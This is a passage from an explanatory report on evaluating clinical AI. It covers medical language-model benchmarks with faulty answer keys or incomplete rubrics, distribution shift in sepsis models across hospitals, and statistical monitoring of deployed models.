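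Shorter windows reduce the mixing of causes and effects, but they also add decisions. A 48-hour stay has 12 four-hour windows or 48 one-hour windows, and each window adds a factor to the patient's statistical weight in the score. In Sun and Tang's more stable group, the effective sample size was above 300 with 8-hour test windows and at most 50 with 1-hour windows. Researchers who shorten the windows to get a more faithful record may therefore end up with a score that depends on very few patients.

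Even a fine time scale can lose a fact that a decision depends on. Lee and colleagues show this with HeartSteps, a study of phone messages that encourage people to walk. A later version of the system used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When the researchers grouped the minute-by-minute step counts into 5-minute blocks, they could not tell which side of the threshold a person was on at about 6.6% of 6,590 decision points. With 30-minute blocks, the figure was typically 49%. Adding back the step total for the previous 40 minutes resolved every case. For the patient in the example, the equivalent would be to keep the last pressure reading before the drug.

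Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural times of decisions and using a method that allows for unequal gaps between them. In the formula for fitted Q-evaluation, the discount γ is then raised to the power of the time until the next decision, and r becomes the reward over that period. This approach requires accurate timestamps. If a nurse starts a drug at 09:40 but enters it at 10:35, after the pressure has recovered, the drug again appears in the record after the recovery, and no choice of window will correct the error.

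Researchers can also test a policy's recommendations directly, without estimating survival. In an American Medical Informatics Association conference abstract, Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao describe an audit of how treatment models change the recommended dose as a patient gets worse. One model lowered the vasopressor dose as blood lactate rose, which contradicted treatment guidelines because rising lactate is a sign of worsening shock, while another model responded consistently. A similar check on the patient in the example would enter a pressure of 52 with no drug yet given and see whether the software recommends one. Such checks can expose a dangerous recommendation that a good average score conceals, but only in situations that someone has thought to test and where doctors already know roughly the right answer.

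## Language models that give medical advice

When software recommends a dose, evaluators can at least compare it with the dose in a treatment record. But a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies, may answer a question about a sick child with several paragraphs of advice. Two good replies can share almost no sentences, and a reply that names the right disease can still include a dangerous dose. Developers therefore compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers.

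### Exams, calculations and rubrics

Early medical benchmarks used multiple-choice exam questions, and the score was the share of answers that matched the answer key. Anyone can mark such a test quickly and get the same result. But an exam question usually supplies the facts that matter and lists the possible answers, while a real patient may leave out the most important symptom.

Other benchmarks test calculation. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examines MedCalc-Bench, in which a model must calculate one of 55 common medical scores or measurements from a published case report. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the value in the answer key.

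Evaluators usually score open-ended advice with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, each worth a number of points. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI built from 5,000 health conversations. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. A second language model, the grader, checks the answer against one criterion at a time. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

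A rubric for a parent's question about a child with a fever might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +8 |
| Asks about other symptoms | +6 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Recommends aspirin | −9 |

A reply that lists the warning signs in plain language but asks no questions scores 12 of 18 points (67%). If it also recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children, it scores 3 (17%).

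Grading answers with rubrics is an improvement on exams. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model identifies aspirin as unsafe for children, but not whether it would ask about other symptoms or tell the family to go to hospital. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists communication, awareness of context and appropriate escalation among the qualities its rubrics assess.

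Detailed criteria also make the grader more reliable. Farrow and colleagues took 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions and measured how often a small grader scored the correct one higher, counting ties as half. The result was 58% with 12 general criteria such as "medically accurate", and 79% with criteria that stated the facts expected for each question. Another model wrote the detailed criteria with access to the source of the correct answer, so the test favoured them.

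### A benchmark with a faulty answer key

MedCalc-Bench has about 11,000 questions, including 1,047 in its test set. Clinicians would have needed a long time to calculate so many answers, so language models did part of the work. GPT-3.5 matched case reports with suitable calculations, GPT-4 extracted the values, and scripts written by the researchers computed the answers.

One question asks for the anion gap, a sign of excess acid in the blood, of a man with a severe complication of diabetes. The gap needs a correction for albumin, a blood protein:

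corrected gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The case report does not mention albumin. GPT-4 apparently used the haemoglobin level, 17.1, which is an impossible value for albumin. The answer key therefore gives the corrected anion gap as 136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75, although the gap before correction is 30, which is far too high. A model that replied that the answer could not be calculated would be marked wrong. In other cases, a script counted part of a coma score twice, or the question asked for a high-blood-sugar correction in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

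Ye and colleagues looked for such errors in two ways. They first gave another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each test question with its answer key and the values used to calculate it, and let the model search the web for the correct formula. They ran this check five times and flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) in which at least four runs found a clinically significant error. A physician on the team reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed with the flag each time.

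They then had Gemini calculate each answer without seeing the key. In 286 cases, or 27.3%, Gemini's answer differed from the key by more than 5% or was "unknown". Three physicians calculated 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. Their answers agreed with Gemini's in 37 cases and with the key in 10.

The 27.3% is the share of answers that were disputed, not the share confirmed to be wrong. The same model made both checks, so the totals may be similar partly because it repeated its mistakes. Its answers still disagreed with the physicians' in 13 of the 50 cases. Some questions have no single right answer. Several could refer to the patient's condition either on arrival or at discharge. The multiplier for converting a high dose of methadone to its morphine equivalent is 12 in an older US guideline and 4.7 in the current one. Even so, the physicians' results leave little doubt that many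 of the original answers were wrong.

The benchmark's creators have since released revised versions with corrected calculations and some new case reports. Ye and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on a revised one. A reader who saw only the scores might think they came from different models.

### How a faulty key teaches the fault

Developers also use answer keys to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model tries several answers to the same question, and an algorithm makes the answers with the highest rewards more likely in future. Ye and colleagues used groups of eight answers. Each answer earned 0.9 for matching the key and 0.1 for having the right format, and the size of the adjustment depended on its advantage:

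advantage = reward for the answer − average reward in the group

Suppose the anion gap question is in the training data. Seven answers correctly state that the gap cannot be calculated, and one gives −2.75 because it confuses haemoglobin with albumin. The correct answers score 0.1 each and the wrong one scores 1, so the average is about 0.21. The wrong answer therefore has an advantage of +0.79, and each correct answer has an advantage of −0.11. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the error and less likely to report that information is missing.

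If the answer key is wrong and none of the eight answers matches it, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The harmful errors are those a model can reproduce, such as the ones made by a script that miscounts every coma score in the same way. A test set with the same errors would then hide the problem, as with the noisy chest X-ray labels.

To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 questions. They based one copy's rewards on the original answer key and the other's on the recalculated key. On 887 test questions, the copy trained with the recalculated key scored 71.4% and the other scored 62.6%.

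However, both copies were graded against the recalculated key, which came from the same procedure that had produced the better copy's training answers. That copy could score higher by learning the procedure's patterns, whether or not they were correct. Much of the gap may come from questions that cannot be answered. The recalculated key has "unknown" for 66 of the 887 test questions, or 7.4%, while the original always has a value, so a copy trained on the original never earned the main reward for declining to answer. The experiment shows that the choice of key changes what a model learns, but only a test graded by physicians could show how much of the difference reflects better medical answers.

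### Errors that leave a rubric score unchanged

A rubric can miss a dangerous error even if every criterion in it is correct. If the reply about the feverish child recommended ten times the right dose of paracetamol, it would still score 67%, because no criterion covers the dose.

Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks. Another model then inserted a single error, chosen from 13 types, into each answer and left the rest unchanged. After automatic checks on the edit, the benchmark's usual grader scored both versions with the same rubric. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

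The score stayed the same in 58% of pairs on HealthBench, 77% on LiveMedBench, which uses cases from online consultations, and 89% on HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' own questions. The results on HealthBench varied widely with the type of error:

| Error inserted | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 73% | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 34% | 6% |
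| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 57% | 39% | 5% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 34% | 56% | 11% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| Wrong dose | 20% | 69% | 12% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 66% | 16% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 16% | 72% | 12% |

An error should never raise the score, so the last column probably reflects inconsistent grading. Some of the drops in score must be noise too. For wrong doses, invented evidence and wrong thresholds, the grader did no better than chance at telling the two versions apart. Yet every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold said it could change the patient's care.

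Physicians writing a rubric can foresee that a model might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital, but they cannot list every number that an answer might get wrong. HealthBench Professional missed even more errors than HealthBench, probably because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

The inserted errors may differ from those that models make on their own, and nobody had checked that the original answers were free of errors. A rubric could still rank models correctly despite its gaps if models that make fewer of the listed errors also make fewer of the others, but the study did not test this. Even a correct ranking would not show how often the best model recommends a dangerous dose.

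Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added the error types to the rubric. The grader then caught 91% of invented evidence, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Second, they had a model check each claim in an answer against web searches. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, this found roughly three-quarters of the errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and they could not tell how many of the flagged claims were real mistakes.

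Developers increasingly use rubric scores as training rewards. An error that no criterion covers then doesn't lower the model's reward. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

### When the experts disagree

Both answer keys and rubrics assume that experts agree on what a good answer is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, argue that high certainty in the reference answers is almost always necessary for a high score. They consider questions where the reference answer is the majority view of a panel. If another expert agrees with that view with probability p, and each answer is independent, the expert's expected accuracy is p. The chance of at least k correct answers out of N is:

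P(at least k correct) = sum, for i from k to N, of [N! ÷ (i! × (N − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

An expert who agrees with the answer key 90% of the time has a better than 99% chance of scoring at least 80 on a 100-question test. If agreement is 60%, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. Coin tosses on yes-or-no questions would average 50% in either case, so the expert's average lead over chance falls from 40 points to 10.

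A study of chest X-rays shows the effect. Elangovan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 3 with three radiologists on 500 images that five other radiologists had labelled. One task was to say whether the image showed a medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. On the 345 images where all five labels agreed, the three radiologists were right 98% of the time and Gemini 72%. On the 50 images where the labels split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. A benchmark containing only images with split labels would have made Gemini look almost as good as the radiologists at this task.

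The argument assumes that the expert's answers vary as the panel's do, but a model that had learned to predict the majority could score 100% even if every vote were three to two. The argument also doesn't apply where a biopsy or a later event settles the question. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%.

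Scores on HealthBench also depend heavily on which conversations and criteria are included. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 60% on the whole benchmark, 32% on a set of harder conversations and 93% on criteria that at least two physicians had validated. The validated criteria may be easier to meet, so physicians' agreement on them may not explain the whole difference.

### What current scores show

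*InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models from November, left out three benchmarks of medical knowledge because the three best of the eight models it tried each scored at least 85 out of 100. It also left out HealthBench because the eight models' scores were too close to tell the models apart.

HealthBench Professional is harder. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, favouring those on which its own recent models did poorly. Among the ten models with the best overall results in *InclusionMed*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores for patient communication (82), clinical decision-making (64) and medical calculation (56). The patient communication and medical calculation categories contain few tasks.

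Such numbers are hard to interpret as levels of safety. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a table of published results, lists a score of 43.7 for answers written by physicians and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product. The physicians were specialists in the relevant field, with web access and no time limit, according to the benchmark's abstract on Wizwand. Their score is unlikely to mean that they gave bad advice more than half the time, since a short, sound answer can miss many of the points on a rubric. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the same benchmark, also warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models supplies the test.

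A near-perfect score on the original MedCalc-Bench would be a reason for concern, although a similar score on an exam would be good evidence that a model knows what the exam covers. If a quarter of the benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that calculated everything correctly would score about 75%, and one that scored 95% must have reproduced many of the mistakes.

A high average can also hide frequent failures. *InclusionMed* includes PhysicianBench, in which models work through 100 cases in a simulated health record, with almost seven checkpoints per case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result, with about 91% of the checkpoints passed, but it passed every checkpoint in only 62 cases.

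Even a perfect result would leave some risk. Suppose a model answered all 525 questions in HealthBench Professional, and physicians checked every word and found no dangerous errors. The rate of dangerous errors on similar questions could still be as high as six in every thousand replies (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The benchmark also supplies the whole conversation up to the model's reply. A model can earn points for asking about other symptoms, but there is no patient to answer the question, misunderstand the advice or ignore it. Only studies with real users can measure how patients respond.

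## Why a score from one hospital or year may not hold in another

Even a score based on correct labels describes only the patients in the test data. Another hospital may treat older people, see the disease less often, use other scanners or record diagnoses differently. A distribution shift is any such difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use.

Different kinds of shift affect the score differently and need different remedies. In the conditions below, X is what the model receives, such as vital signs or a scan, and Y is whether the patient has the disease. P(X) is the distribution of findings among all patients, and P(Y | X) is the probability of disease given the findings.

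### The main kinds of shift

The mix of patients may differ, even though the same findings still lead to the same diagnosis (P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones.

A model's AUROC can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if its risk estimates remain correct. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 1% risk of sepsis and half have a 19% risk, and a model assigns every patient the correct figure. Its AUROC is 0.75. At a second hospital, which treats many people with cancer, 90% of patients are in the high-risk group. The model's estimates are still correct, but its AUROC is only 0.56, because it now gives both patients the same score in most pairs of one sick and one healthy patient.

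A disease can also become more or less common without any change in how it appears in the patients who have it. P(Y) then changes but P(X | Y) does not. A flu outbreak has this effect if the new cases have the same symptoms as earlier ones.

Other shifts come from how a hospital measures and records things. New equipment changes P(X | Z), the distribution of findings X given the true state Z of a patient's body. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a model developed on brain scans from a high-resolution research scanner and then used with ordinary clinical scanners. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports a similar effect in four image-recognition networks trained to find cancer that had spread, using tissue slides from four hospitals. Their AUROC was 7% lower on average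 on slides from a fifth hospital with a different staining protocol. In the same study, a modest change in brightness lowered the sensitivity of a prize-level melanoma model from 59% to 47%.

Differences in coding practice change P(L | Y), the probability that a patient whose true condition is Y is recorded with label L. Castro and colleagues point out that centres in an international project may use different grading scales, or that trainees may assign the labels at one centre and senior radiologists at another. The score can then change even if the patients and the model's outputs are identical.

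Hospitals also differ in which measurements they take and when. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) defines clinical presence shift as a change in these measurement patterns while the patients and their outcomes stay the same. For example, one hospital may measure lactate only when a doctor is worried about a patient, while another measures it in everyone. A model that learned at the first hospital to treat a lactate order as a warning sign would overestimate risk at the second.

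Finally, the relation between findings and disease, P(Y | X), can change. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, may suggest infection in someone who arrives with a fever, but surgery raises it too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate had a significant association in all nine services. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages do not directly measure how much the relation changed.

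Different kinds of data shift can be hard to tell apart. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that performs badly at a new hospital. Attempts to fix it achieve little until investigators notice that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The biology of sepsis is the same at both hospitals, but the same recorded vital signs no longer imply the same risk.

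### When the disease becomes rarer

Suppose the recommender with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity moves from a hospital where 10% of patients are sick to one where 2% are, and nothing else changes.

| Per 10,000 patients | 10% sick | 2% sick |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sick patients | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 950 | 190 |
| False flags | 450 | 490 |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 28% |
| Sick patients among those not flagged | 50 of 8,600 | 10 of 9,320 |

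Sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, but at the second most flags are false. A clinician who has learned to trust a flag at the first hospital would be wrong to trust it as much at the second, though the absence of a flag is more reassuring there.

Predicted risks also become wrong. When only prevalence has changed, a simple formula corrects them. It uses odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

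corrected odds = predicted odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

Here the prevalence odds fall from 1/9 to 1/49, so every patient's odds shrink by a factor of about 5.4. A predicted risk of 50% should be about 16%. Guan and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate underestimates risk where the rate is 20%. By the same formula, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have a true risk of 49%.

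This correction takes little effort, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that it assumes nothing except prevalence has shifted. If a model's average predicted risk doubles, the disease may have become more common, or the hospital may have bought a new scanner. If the scanner caused the increase, adjusting for prevalence would build its effect into every patient's predicted risk.

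A change in prevalence alone does not change the AUROC, because neither the sick nor the healthy patients look any different. A large difference in AUROC between hospitals therefore means that something besides prevalence differs.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in nine hospitals

According to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Lyons and colleagues compared how the model's first version performed in nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer.

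In the results Patel and colleagues obtained for each hospital, the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56. In the other seven, sepsis rates ranged from 4.0% to 8.2% and AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72, with little relation between the two. The overall pattern of lower AUROCs where sepsis is more common therefore depends heavily on two hospitals.

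Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. The cancer hospital example shows another way a sicker population can lower the AUROC, even when every predicted risk is correct. Nine hospitals are too few to separate these explanations, because a hospital with many cancer patients may also have more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

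The second version has a similar pattern. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.85 at two academic centres that treat complex cases, and 0.90 and 0.92 at two health systems that include community or safety-net hospitals. Dutta and colleagues found the pattern within a single health system, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to the narrower range of risk among sicker patients.

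### Sepsis Watch in four emergency departments

Some models keep more of their accuracy in new settings. Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis, using hospital records from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. Two belonged to acute hospitals, in Akron and Barberton, and two were freestanding, in Green and Wadsworth.

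The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports an AUROC at Duke of 0.88 in the original validation and 0.94 in a later group of patients, though its discussion section gives the original figure as 0.83. In Ohio, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. The preprint also reports results with all four departments using the same alert threshold of 0.6.

| Department | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
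|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Akron | 3.83% | 0.919 | 83.8% | 19.5% |
| Barberton | 3.70% | 0.906 | 82.1% | 18.6% |
| Wadsworth | 1.92% | 0.928 | 86.1% | 17.9% |
| Green | 1.05% | 0.960 | 91.0% | 12.8% |

Green had the highest AUROC and sensitivity but the lowest positive predictive value, as expected where sepsis is rare. If each department instead chose a threshold at which one alert in five was correct, the model would find 76% of sepsis cases in Akron but only 27% in Green. Valan and colleagues' conclusion that performance varied little between sites holds for the AUROC, but a nurse in Green would see a larger share of false alerts than a nurse in Akron.

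The study is still good evidence that a sepsis model can keep its ability to rank patients in another state, several years later. Its AUROCs cannot be compared directly with the Epic model's in the nine hospitals, because emergency visits include many low-risk patients. The test was also retrospective, and most of the researchers work at Duke. The study's definition of sepsis required a blood culture order, so it left out any sepsis that nobody suspected.

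### Did the model change, or the labels?

Shift and label noise can combine to lower a score even if the labels are just as accurate as before. In the earlier example, labels with 95% sensitivity and specificity reduced the recommender's apparent sensitivity from 95% to 66% when 10% of patients were sick. If only 2% are sick, equally accurate labels reduce it to 30%.

A new hospital may also record the disease differently. Suppose the first hospital's labels are correct. At a second hospital, 1,000 of 10,000 patients are again sick, and the recommender again flags 950 of them, along with 450 healthy patients. But this hospital records the disease in only half of the sick patients the recommender flagged and half of those it missed.

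| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive label | 475 | 25 |
| Negative label | 925 | 8,575 |

The disease now appears to affect 5% of patients instead of 10%. The recommender's specificity appears to be 90% instead of 95%, and its positive predictive value 34% instead of 68%. The disease is no rarer here and the recommender raises no more false alarms, though an analyst could reasonably conclude both from these figures.

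Statistical methods can divide a change in performance into parts, but they do not solve this problem by themselves. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this formula:

change in average error = (E₁[e₀(X)] − E₀[e₀(X)]) + E₁[e₁(X) − e₀(X)]

The difference in a recommender's average error between an old and a new hospital has two parts. The first is the effect of having a different mix of patients. The second is the change in error among patients with the same findings. Because analysts calculate errors from the recorded labels, changes in coding and changes in the disease both count toward the second part.

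Expert review of a sample at each site can distinguish a change in the labels from a change in the model's performance. Reviewers draw patients at random from each of the four cells of the table and read their full records, without seeing the recommender's output or the hospital's code. If only the labels changed, a review of 100 of the 925 flagged patients with a negative label should find that about 51 are sick. Scaled up to all 925, this gives about 475 more correct flags and restores the positive predictive value to 68%. If the reviewers found no sick patients among the 100, the extra false alarms would probably be real. If they found 20, the positive predictive value would be about 47%, and both the labels and the model's performance would have changed.

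Reviewers at both hospitals need the same written definition of the disease, and both teams should read some of the same records to check that they apply it the same way. They also need to review enough cases of the disease. Dutta and colleagues checked their data extraction and sepsis definitions against 35 randomly chosen records. If they drew these from all visits, only about one would have involved sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. A check with so few cases can catch a programming mistake but cannot measure how accurate the labels are.

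Hospitals differ in whom they test as well as whom they treat, which makes scores even harder to compare. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied this problem in intensive care patients at several hospitals. The researchers knew whether a patient had an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, only if clinicians had ordered the test within 24 hours. Methods that corrected only for differences in patients, or only for missing test results, could misstate how well a model would perform. A method that corrected for both had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the source data.

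### What external validation and local testing leave unknown

External validation tests a model on data from places or periods that its developers did not use. It can expose a model that works only where it was developed, but a good average does not guarantee a good result at the next hospital. Patel and colleagues combined 11 results for the first Epic model into an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for that average. If the 11 results came from a random sample of hospitals, a rough 95% range for one more hospital would be 0.50 to 0.80, which runs from no better than chance to fairly good.

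A model's performance can also change over time. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven acute kidney injury models over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates. Another study found that models predicting deaths in Maryland hospitals could stay effective for more than a year before gradually declining. A language model may itself be changed. When researchers repeated questions from a radiology exam several months later, GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

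With local testing, a hospital doesn't have to guess whether another hospital's result applies, and it can choose its own alert threshold. To detect 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

Small hospitals may have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 11,215 visits in less than six months, but only 31 with sepsis under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. If a model detected 25 of the 31, its sensitivity would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 91%. Waiting for more cases narrows the interval, but the patients or the equipment may change in the meantime.

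A local average can also hide harm to a small group. Singh and colleagues imagine a readmission model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. If the whole drop fell on a group that made up 5% of patients, accuracy within that group could have fallen from 85% to 45%. They developed a test that searches for such groups and for the variables that might explain the drop. Users must decide in advance how small a group and how large a drop matter, so the test can miss smaller groups or smaller drops.

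### What retraining can and cannot repair

Whether retraining helps depends on the kind of shift. Castro and colleagues explain that developers can correct for a known change in prevalence by weighting sick and healthy cases differently in training. If readers label images differently, experts may need to relabel some of the data. If the disease itself looks different, developers can't correct for this without strong assumptions about how it differs, but a hospital with enough correctly labelled local cases can train on those instead.

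Local training seems to help sepsis models. Valan and colleagues describe a study by Moor and colleagues in which models had an AUROC of 0.84 on data from the hospitals where they were developed and 0.76 elsewhere. Fine-tuning on a small amount of local data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Mass General Brigham trained the second Epic model on about 250,000 of its own visits and obtained an AUROC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic reported from its three development sites. But neither Dutta's study nor Wong's compared the model with an untuned copy on the same patients, so they cannot show how much local training contributed.

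Kuhn and Buettner retrained their tissue-slide models on images altered to imitate differences in staining and preparation. This recovered at most 15% of the accuracy lost at the fifth hospital, though it did better than standard alterations.

Retraining also carries risks. If a hospital records diagnosis codes for only half of the patients who have a disease, a model retrained on those codes will predict half as much disease as there is, yet look well calibrated when tested against the same codes. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new data loses what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups of patients. A few months of local test data may contain too few of those patients to reveal the loss. Because retraining changes the model, earlier validation studies no longer describe it exactly, and the hospital has to test it again on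 patients whose data it did not use for training.

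## Monitoring during operation

A hospital that has tested a recommender on its own patients knows how well it worked during the test, but the patients, equipment or software may change the following week. Monitoring during operation means continuing to check a deployed system's inputs, outputs and errors so that staff can find such changes before many patients are harmed. A full monitoring system logs what the software received and recommended, tests whether its inputs have changed, and estimates its performance before diagnoses are available. It also compares the recommendations for a sample of patients with verified diagnoses. If something seems wrong, it raises an alarm, and someone must have the authority to act on it.

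### Logging inputs and recommendations

For each recommendation, the log needs to include the values the model received, when it received them, the model version, the alert threshold and the output. It should also show whether a clinician saw the recommendation and what they did next. The patient's record cannot replace this log, because staff may later correct a blood result or add a missing one, and the record then no longer shows the values the model received.

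Simple checks on the log can catch some faults as soon as they affect the first patient. Guan and colleagues distinguish the gradual decline of a model from a sudden failure caused by a single bad input, such as an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory result. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a new records system can change the units of laboratory results. If a hospital switches its glucose results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, a normal value of 100 becomes 5.6. A model that expects the old unit would interpret 5.6 as a deadly low glucose level. A rule that rejects impossible values would stop this error, but it would not detect that a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter.

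### Testing for changed inputs

To find smaller changes, analysts compare recent patients with patients from a reference period. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time. For age, it calculates the share of patients in each period who are at or below every possible age, and takes the largest gap between the two shares, D. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if

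D > 1.36 × √[(n₀ + n₁) ÷ (n₀ × n₁)]

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of patients in the two periods. With 200 patients in each, the gap has to exceed 13.6 percentage points. With 10,000 in each, 1.9 points is enough. A large hospital could therefore get an alarm because the share of patients under 65 had fallen from 50% to 48%, even if the recommender worked equally well at all ages.

Dolin and colleagues argue that a change in inputs and a fall in performance are separate statistical hypotheses that need separate tests. Let P₀(X) and P₁(X) be the input distributions before and after deployment, M₀ and M₁ the model's performance in those two periods, and τ the largest fall in performance the hospital will tolerate.

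| Question | Hypothesis that the test tries to reject | Needs diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | P₀(X) = P₁(X) | No |
| Has performance fallen too far? | M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ | Yes |

A recommender's inputs and the relationship between those inputs and patients' outcomes can each change without the other. If a new variant of a virus makes people with mild symptoms seriously ill, the recommender may miss many of them even though its inputs look the same as before. A test of the inputs cannot detect this, no matter how many patients it includes.

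Testing each variable separately can also miss a change in how the variables are related. For example, average age and average blood pressure may stay the same while low blood pressure becomes more common among older patients. Analysts can instead measure the overall difference between patients from the two periods across all variables at once, and use a permutation test to judge whether that difference is larger than chance would produce. A computer pools the patients, randomly reassigns them to the two periods, and recalculates the difference, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Such a test tends to need more patients as the number of variables grows.

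Dolin and colleagues propose testing a model's performance only after detecting a change in the data. Their check for changes includes testing whether the relation between findings and disease has changed, which requires diagnoses. If a hospital skipped this test to save work and waited for the inputs to change, it would never test the model's performance on the new variant.

### Estimating performance before labels arrive

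Verified diagnoses often come late. If a model predicts death within 90 days, nobody can score today's predictions for three months. Label-free methods try to fill the gap by estimating performance from the model's own predicted risks:

estimated sensitivity = sum of the risks of flagged patients ÷ sum of the risks of all patients

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, each with a predicted risk of 60%, and leaves 9,000 unflagged, each with a predicted risk of 1%. If these risks are right, 600 of the flagged patients and 90 of the unflagged ones are sick. The estimated sensitivity is 600 ÷ 690, or 87%, and the estimated accuracy is 95.1%.

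Now suppose the new variant has raised the true risk of the unflagged patients to 3%. The model misses 270 sick patients instead of 90, so its true sensitivity is 69% and its true accuracy is 93.3%. Both estimates stay the same because the model's outputs have not changed. The accuracy estimate is wrong by only 1.8 percentage points, but the sensitivity estimate is wrong by 18.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a more refined version called MOVAL. It first uses labelled cases from the original setting to correct the model's confidence separately for each diagnosis, because neural networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages the results of three estimation methods.

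Across three image-classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value. These errors were smaller than those of the best existing methods, but a hospital that wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80% cannot rely on an estimate that is typically off by more than 10 points. Only one of the tasks was medical, the classification of skin lesions in seven collections from other institutions. The other two used everyday photographs that the researchers had distorted.

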